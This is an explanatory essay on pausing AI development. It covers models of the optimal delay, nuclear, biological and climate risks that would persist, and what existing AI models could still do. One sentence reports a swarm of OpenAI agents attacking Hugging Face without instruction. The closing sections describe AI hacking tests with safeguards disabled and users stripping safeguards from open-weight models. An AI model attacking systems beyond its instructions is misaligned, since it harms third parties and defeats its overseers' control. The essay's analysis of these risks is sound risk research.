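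Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety research is fast, because the research soon removes most of the risk, and often short when research is slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The finding is less robust when safety progress is slow. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best delay for an 80% starting risk and 1% yearly progress rises from 14 years to 76. With a 50% risk and no progress, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

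A more detailed version of the model divides the wait into the time before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of that pause, because researchers could finally test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. The fastest gains might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress. In many versions of the model it is best to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists, and in some it is best to hurry to reach that point.

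It might be better still to adjust the delay as test results come in. In another version, researchers run a new test each time they cut the danger by a further 20%, and a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Repeated failures justify waiting longer, and repeated passes justify launching sooner. These tests are weak, since a system with a 20% risk of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. They also help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a failure.

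In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. Few people would accept a 95% chance of universal death for a small chance of living a thousand years. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

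In the comments on the LessWrong version, Bostrom replies that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to inform it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison fails on the point Haggstrom cares about, because a heart patient risks one life and can refuse, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who said no.

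Readers in the same discussion disagreed about whether people care enough about the future for its omission from Bostrom's model to matter. One argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Another replied that birth rates are falling and that people in a survey did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Both could be right, because people may care much more about their parents' health than about the next thousand generations and still want a longer delay than the model implies, since it gives those generations no weight.

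Bostrom says in his replies that he sees this perspective as one part of a more complicated moral view, not the whole truth. Haggstrom anticipates that defence and considers it evasive, because Bostrom is responsible for which questions he publishes on now and which he leaves for later. One LessWrong reader expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the slogan as a vague case for going faster. Bostrom states in the paper that it supports no particular policy, but he phrases many of its conclusions as if they applied without that qualification.

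Bostrom himself reached almost the opposite conclusion two decades ago. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argued that, on a utilitarian view, a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. This holds only if waiting carries almost no risk. At a background extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would probably not survive the first thousand years. Counting future people therefore justifies a longer delay, but not an unlimited one. The yearly risk of waiting is then measured by the chance of extinction, which is probably at least ten times smaller than the 2.5% annual mortality it replaces. This accounts for most of the difference between a delay of eight months and one of a few decades.

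### When the danger grows during the wait

Both models treat the launch as a single event. In practice, companies release one AI system after another, and each may be dangerous while people wait for the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this process over an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

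Gan's main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of permanently losing control of AI during such a takeoff at 75%. The figures are illustrative, and Gan calls them "judgments, not estimates". Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. The model is more useful for showing how the effects of a pause interact than for predicting their size.

Gan's hazard at any moment is

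[state hazard + (step hazard × speed of progress)] × e^(−K)

Here, state hazard is the monthly risk from the current model, and step hazard is the risk from each advance to a stronger model. K is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that adding about 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

A pause only postpones the step hazard, while the state hazard continues. If nobody learns anything during the pause and development then resumes as before, the pause has only added exposure. A permanently slower pace has the same problem. In one of Gan's calculations, a rule cuts the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

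A pause that would otherwise add risk can reduce it if compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months whether or not it is developing stronger models. After a 12-month pause, the company would have four times as much compute as when it stopped, so it would pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause at the start of the takeoff adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, H, because the early models are comparatively safe, and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything during the pause.

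Starting the pause later changes its benefit little but increases the exposure, because the company pauses with a more dangerous model in use. The benefit and the exposure are equal if the pause starts at month 12.8. A 12-month pause that starts after that increases the total risk if no one learns anything during it.

This result depends on two favourable assumptions. Gan counts no danger after the takeoff ends, so rushing through the last stages reduces total exposure. Gan also assumes that the danger of each step does not depend on how fast companies take it. Many people worry about a compute overhang, in which unused computing capacity builds up during a pause and progress afterwards is too fast to control. If faster steps are much more dangerous, catching up after a pause could cancel its benefit or make the pause harmful.

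A pause that produces safety knowledge has a much larger effect. Under Gan's version of the waiting condition, a short pause lowers total risk if the knowledge gained each month, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later danger, so a month's pause lowers H by about 0.117. In the model, a 12-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would have about that effect, so this result is not independent evidence that pauses work.

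A pause becomes less valuable as the takeoff continues, and with ordinary safety research its value turns negative at month 15.9. This happens at month 16.7 if the company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety work during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it uses all its compute to serve customers. By then the current model is very dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. These dates don't account for growth in compute.

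In the scenario, a pause can come too late even though most of the danger is still ahead. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest.

A government might also promise to keep the danger below a limit and to finish before a rival catches up. In Gan's example, the limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and development can take at most 12 months longer than at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, that would take 17 months at the assumed productivity. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

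A company could keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. It would spend a year on safety research alone, then repeat its original development path with a smaller share of its enlarged compute, using the rest for more safety research. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would receive nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a government could not yet know whether it reaches 69%.

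### What would people do with the extra time?

In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Amodei thinks the pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

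In terms of the waiting condition, Amodei claims that r was close to zero in 2023 and is now high. This is plausible, since researchers can study deception much more easily in a model that deceives people. But he does not estimate r, and Gan remarks that a regulator cannot rely on Amodei's optimism.

If Amodei is right about current research, the condition supports waiting much longer than he suggests. Suppose safety work would halve a 20% risk in two years and could keep halving it at that rate. With a background hazard of 0.2% a year, the best delay would be about ten years. Ending the delay after two years would require a reason outside this simple model, such as a rival catching up or researchers running out of easy problems.

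The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the 2023 letter on different grounds in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, and valued it almost entirely for its symbolism, its precedent and the groundwork it would lay. Like Amodei, he did not expect six months of research on GPT-4 to make much difference, but they differed over whether practice at pausing was worth having. Companies and governments in 2026 are still arguing about how to verify a slowdown, so an earlier attempt might have been useful even if the scientists had learned nothing.

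A pause in 2023 could also have backfired. Bostrom lists a premature pause among the ways that slowing down can go wrong, because people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A 2023 pause would have added little exposure, since the models were weak, and its main harm might have been to make people less willing to pause later. Nobody knows whether that harm would have outweighed the value of practicing a pause.

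In the basic version of Gan's model, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very start of the takeoff, because knowledge gained then makes every later step safer. A later start becomes clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete as AI changes. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the knowledge becomes obsolete, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than pausing at the start. Gan's starting point is already far beyond GPT-4, so this does not show that a pause in 2023 would have been well timed.

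Other critics doubt that Amodei should judge the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without arguing that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both objections are reasons to want an independent judgment of how much safety work a slowdown would produce, though neither shows that his timing is wrong.

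Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" (quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*). By September he thought current events justified slowing down. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to.

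Waiting for evidence avoids a wasted pause, but it can leave little time to act. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the combined hazard reaches 5% a month at month 13.1, and an ordinary safety pause stops being useful at month 15.9. A government that waited for the hazard to reach 5% would have less than three months to notice it, agree on a response and stop development.

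## Which nuclear, biological and climate dangers would remain?

Nuclear weapons, biological knowledge and climate change would all remain even if invention stopped. Slowing technology would do little about the danger of nuclear war, could raise or lower the danger of an engineered disease, and would probably make climate change worse.

### The weapons already in place

In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available to their armed forces, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,000 warheads were assigned to missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, ready to fire within minutes. Nearly all of these high-alert warheads belong to Russia and the United States.

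The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than old ones leave them.

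Delays in weapons programmes suggest that slower technology can leave a country with older weapons without reducing their number. The next American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late, so the United States will keep its present Minuteman III missiles until at least 2050 instead of retiring them in the mid-2030s.

Legal limits on nuclear weapons have largely gone. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a shared limit for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Lewis and Stein mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August the treaty had no successor. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington refused to negotiate under current conditions, according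 to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant. The treaty's end also stopped the official declarations that outside researchers had used to check their estimates.

On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Donald Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has little reason to accept a cap when the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which is a hopeful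 sign.

### How likely is nuclear war?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of experts so far, asked for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. A sample of the American public said 10%.

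Williams and colleagues also converted the results of earlier surveys into yearly rates. The last two rows of this table show the results of their own survey, converted the same way.

| Who answered | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 0.68% |
| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Security experts, 2015 | A war deadlier than the Second World War | 0.45% |
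| Experts, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 0.11–0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 0.05–0.06% |
| Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. A single bomb would count as an attack in the 2005 survey but would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity. But experts also disagree widely on the same question. Scouras (2019) notes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that the 79 people in the 2005 survey put the chance of an attack in the next ten years anywhere from 0 to 100%. Only 18 of them gave answers in the most common range, 1 to 9%.

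The chance of war is hard to estimate even in hindsight. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred. Their estimates differ by a factor of at least 30, although both men had managed the crisis.

Some of the highest estimates now look too high. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated a 20% yearly chance of terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb in an American or European city, which implies about a 90% chance within a decade. No such attack has happened, which is evidence against Garwin's figure. But the absence of nuclear war between states does very little to show whether its yearly chance is 0.1% or 1%, because decades without one are likely in either case.

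A few people have tried to estimate the risk from the causes of war instead of asking for an overall impression. Martin Hellman, an engineer, put the chance of a future crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear use at between 0.2% and 1% a year. A chapter in a later book that Scouras edited puts the chance of nuclear deterrence failing at about 1% a year. *Nuclear weapons*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a 20 to 50% chance of nuclear war within a century, or roughly 0.2 to 0.7% a year. These analyses still rely on guesses about how often crises would start and how often they would escalate.

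Over a century, a yearly risk of 0.05% compounds to about 5%, and a yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63%. Williams and colleagues had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars they asked about would be fought.

The experts' views on what would change the risk are more informative than their total estimates. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the chance of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and gave that invasion a 25% chance by 2030. Submarines becoming easier to detect, a kind of technical change that people often fear, made no difference to the median forecast. Neither did summits between adversaries, which is a reason not to expect much from Shenzhen alone.

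*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) combined expert forecasts into a network of causes and estimated a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. The estimate was 3.4% if the United States stationed nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it did not. By these estimates, the risk could triple without any new technology. The model treats each crisis separately, so it omits the possibility that wars over Taiwan and in Korea might start together.

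### What would a nuclear war do?

In a nuclear war, hunger might kill more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. Rain removes soot fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and block sunlight. The resulting cooling, called nuclear winter, would make harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

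*Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Even the smaller number is about a quarter of humanity, well above the 15% that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. Reisner and colleagues predict much less soot and therefore a less severe outcome.

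Scientists mostly agree that a large quantity of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgment, since nuclear winter would make striking first close to suicidal. That may well be true, but estimating the soot still requires knowing how well a modern city burns.

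The US National Academies reviewed the research for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and did not side with either camp. The committee found uncertainty at every step, from how rubble burns to how fast rain would wash out the soot, and this uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's stockpiles would allow, and that countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. The largest war it recommends for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, slightly fewer than are on high alert now. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

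Scouras argues that there is no credible scenario in which nuclear war leaves nobody to repopulate the earth, and *Extinction of the human species* also considers direct extinction unlikely. 80,000 Hours reports estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century ranging from 0.005% to 1%, and its own estimate is about 0.01%.

Even the highest of those estimates, 1% a century, is only about 0.01% a year. In the earlier example of a technology with a 20% launch risk, lowering the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year lengthens the best delay from 30 years to about 53. Someone who wants to prevent any war that kills millions would use a higher hazard and launch sooner, provided that the new technology would end the danger of such a war. That is a big assumption, because the technology could just as easily cause one.

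Slower technology would therefore make only a modest difference to nuclear risk. It might keep some destabilising weapons out of service. It might also keep AI out of launch decisions and in the supporting roles that Kristensen and Korda think it now has in nuclear command. But experts in the 2024 survey most favoured a secure communications network for leaders and national reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch, and neither measure depends on the pace of invention. The experts gave each only a 15% chance of being adopted.

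### Biological knowledge

Much of the danger from disease lies in information that is already public. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, and since the early 2000s they have known how to build some viruses from their sequences. Universities teach the underlying methods because medicine depends on them, and companies sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories around the world. A government could close a company or restrict a journal, but it could not retrieve all the DNA and information they have already distributed.

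A disease can do enormous harm without being engineered. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back in 1977, probably because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and by one common estimate killed about 700,000 people. The 1977 outbreak suggests that research can unintentionally cause a pandemic, though neither outbreak shows how bad a deliberately designed disease could be.

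Turning published knowledge into a working biological weapon is still very difficult. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its secret biological weapons programme. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. The need for practical skill has protected the world up to now, but that protection could weaken even if invention stopped. More people would go on learning the methods, and services that few laboratories can afford today might become routine.

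The main safeguard in the DNA trade is screening. Suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily promised to do this, and the group has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the rule did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

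Screening coverage can also be worse in practice than on paper. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Better software and a legal duty to use it would fix much of this problem, but would do nothing about equipment and material that laboratories already own.

Expert estimates of the risk are at least as uncertain as those for nuclear war, since no engineered pandemic has happened. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2024 nuclear survey, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Before allowing for new AI capabilities, its median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a century would be about 26%.

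Forecasters give much larger disasters lower probabilities and disagree more about them. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. For human extinction, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. Toby Ord gives a higher estimate for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, about one in thirty over a century. As Trammell's reply to Issa Rice implies, most of that risk probably comes from things nobody can do yet, so Ord's estimate overstates the danger that would remain after a halt.

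Restricting only the few experiments that make diseases more dangerous would lose little of medical value, but a general slowdown in biology would be much riskier. Researchers designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised some of them within a year. Decades of earlier research unrelated to Covid-19 made this possible. If biology had stopped in 1990, the virus could still have spread, and people would have waited far longer for a vaccine.

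### Warming that has already been caused

Climate scientists have measured how much future change is already committed, which nobody has managed to do for nuclear or biological dangers. The amount depends on what people assume would stop.

If all carbon dioxide emissions stopped tomorrow, the oceans would keep warming in response to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, which would tend to raise surface temperatures. But the oceans and plants would also keep absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, which would tend to lower them. The two effects roughly cancel. MacDougall and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared a range of climate models to estimate the temperature change after emissions stop, called the zero emissions commitment. They found that the world would be 0.07 °C cooler, on average, after fifty years, with individual models ranging from 0.36 °C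 cooler to 0.29 °C warmer.

If greenhouse gas concentrations stayed constant instead, warming would continue for centuries, because the oceans are slow to warm and carbon dioxide levels would not fall to offset this. *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* (Zhou et al., 2021) estimated that the world would eventually be about 2.3 °C warmer than before industrialization. At the time, it had warmed by a little over 1 °C.

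Carbon dioxide concentrations would stay constant only if people kept emitting enough to replace what the oceans and plants absorb. Estimates of warming at constant concentrations therefore depend on decades of further emissions. People often quote these estimates as warming that nobody can now prevent, for example when they say it is too late because another degree is "in the pipeline".

Burning coal and oil also produces tiny particles that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming. They fall out of the air within weeks, so ending all emissions at once would cause a burst of warming before shorter-lived greenhouse gases such as methane declined. Dvorak and colleagues (2022) estimated that if all emissions had stopped in 2021, there would have been a 42% chance of temperatures peaking above 1.5 °C and a 2% chance of their passing 2 °C. If emissions followed a middling path until stopping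 in 2029, the chance of passing 1.5 °C would be 66%. Human activity had warmed the world by about 1.36 °C in 2024, according to a yearly update by Forster and colleagues.

The sea will keep rising long after the air stops getting hotter, because deep water takes centuries to warm and expand and ice sheets will continue to melt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expects the sea to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2 °C. Box and colleagues (2022) estimated that Greenland alone will add at least 27 centimetres in response to the climate of recent decades, whatever people emit from now on, but they could not say how quickly. Some damage to low-lying cities is therefore already unavoidable, although they may have anywhere from a few generations to many centuries to prepare.

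A third kind of commitment is economic. Tong and colleagues (2019) added up what the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit if people used them normally until they wore out. The total was about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a little over half of it from power stations. By the IPCC's central estimate, a thousand billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C of warming, so this total would add about 0.3 °C. It is also about five times what Forster and colleagues estimated the world could emit from the start of 2025 and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

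Owners can close a coal plant before it has run for forty years if something cheaper replaces it or a government pays them to, so these emissions are committed in a much weaker sense than the melting of Greenland. Some of the emissions that Tong and colleagues counted have already happened, and countries have since built new plants.

### Why slower technology would make climate change worse

If technology stood still, cars, furnaces and power stations would keep contributing to climate change because they emit greenhouse gases in normal use, whereas weapons do not explode merely because time passes.

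People could still build many solar panels, wind turbines and batteries during a halt, because those already exist and are often cheap. But the International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that about 35% of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. Those technologies matter most for heavy industry and long-distance transport.

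The world emits about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If slower technological progress kept emissions at that level for five extra years before the same decline began, the additional 210 billion tonnes would warm the planet by roughly 0.09 °C. Twenty years of delay would add four times as much. The warming from a five-year delay is small compared with the 2.8 °C that the United Nations Environment Programme expected by 2100 under 2025 policies, but it would last for centuries.

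Slowing AI alone would not directly hold back solar panels, and it would reduce the growth in electricity demand from data centres. But it could also slow research that might have produced better batteries or cleaner steel. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Climate change is also the least likely of the three dangers to kill everyone quickly, though Ord puts its existential risk over the next century at about one in a thousand, the same as for nuclear war. Less extreme harm is much more certain. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress.

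### What can people undo?

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three dangers to remove physically. Governments have already dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, using the technology available at the time. But the know-how remains, and so does the plutonium, which takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Scouras warns that a smaller arsenal would make a war less destructive but might make leaders more willing to risk one, and that experts often cannot tell which effect would be stronger.

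Published biological knowledge cannot be taken back. Even if a laboratory destroys its samples of a virus, someone with enough skill may be able to make it again from a public genetic sequence. People can still reduce the harm by controlling who can buy the materials and by detecting outbreaks sooner. Being able to vaccinate everyone within a month would also make a disease far less dangerous than it is today, even if the instructions for making it were still public.

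Some parts of climate change are easier to reverse than others. A power station can close in a day, but the carbon dioxide it has already emitted will warm the planet for centuries unless someone removes it from the air, which is possible but expensive. Even then, the sea would keep rising for a long time, and no one can bring back an extinct species. But total warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, so every tonne that people avoid still makes the world a little cooler than it would have been, however much they have already emitted.

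## What harm could existing AI systems do if no stronger ones were built?

If every company stopped training stronger AI models in December 2026, the existing models would keep working, and attackers already use some of them to break into computer systems. A company can switch off a model in an evening, which nobody can do with a nuclear arsenal, but this gets rid of the model only if nobody else has a copy.

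### Which models could anyone still withdraw?

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A company that hosts a model keeps this file on its own computers, and customers use the model over the internet. The company can turn the model off for everybody or cut off a single customer. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the file and run the model without the company's help or knowledge.

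A hosted model can be withdrawn quickly, as happened in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on 12 June, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) explains that the company did this to be sure of complying. It presumably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

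The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". A hosted model can therefore be restored as easily as it is withdrawn, so withdrawing one reduces the danger only while the company or the government keeps it offline.

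If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped it from offering new downloads, but every existing copy would have kept working. Copies are also easy to hide. Kimi-K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single large hard drive.

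Running a model of that size is harder than storing it, because it takes a cluster of expensive chips. A government could therefore make the largest open-weight models harder to use by controlling chips and cloud computing. But smaller models need much less hardware, and people around the world already own many suitable chips.

Hosting also lets a company refuse requests and watch for misuse. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could keep trying until a request got through, but each attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice and close the account. Nobody monitors how an open-weight model is used, and users can remove its safeguards altogether, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)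 points out.

### How far behind are the models that anyone can copy?

The best open-weight models are probably between four and eight months behind the best hosted ones. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of AI capability. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models seem to lag slightly more in hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, eight months behind.

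Developers' own results can make the gap look smaller. Kimi-K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published scores, but Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the independent estimates are a better guide.

If open-weight models lag hosted ones by six or seven months, the best open-weight model in December 2026 would be about as good at hacking as the best hosted models of May or June. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network. If Epoch AI's index is a good guide to that kind of task, people can now download a model with similar ability, and no later agreement could take it away from them.

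The danger after a halt would depend on whom it covered. If it stopped only the leading companies, developers of open-weight models could catch up with them, perhaps within a year. Anyone could then run a model as strong as today's best without safeguards, so the danger would grow even if no one built a stronger model. To prevent this, a halt would have to cover every capable developer and stop companies from publishing the weights of models they now host.

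### What can the strongest models break into?

On 1 December, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the help of a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier tests, it had no deliberately planted weak point for the model to find.

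Each model had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. It started with a connection to the network but no login, and received no instructions beyond the goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the conditions in more detail.

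| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The low cost may matter more than the perfect score. At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. Even if only one in a hundred succeeded against a real company, the attacker would get about six break-ins without hiring any skilled hackers.

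But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the experiment. The network ran automatic security software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, the computers lacked recent security updates, and a setup mistake gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended.

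Unlike most company networks, the network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. This could make it easier to attack than a real one, or harder, since large old networks tend to have more forgotten weak points. All 23 successes were against this same network, so they show that the models can reliably break into it but not how often they would succeed elsewhere. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

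AISI said its findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in the company's safety rules. Under those rules, a model is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test is closer to the second criterion. It is good evidence of what the models can do when no one is actively defending the target, but much weaker evidence of what they could do against an organisation with an alert security team.

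### What have attackers actually done?

Real attacks have been less impressive so far. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said on 24 November it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined software made for testing security with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Criminals and state-sponsored groups have both used such software, and one program was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

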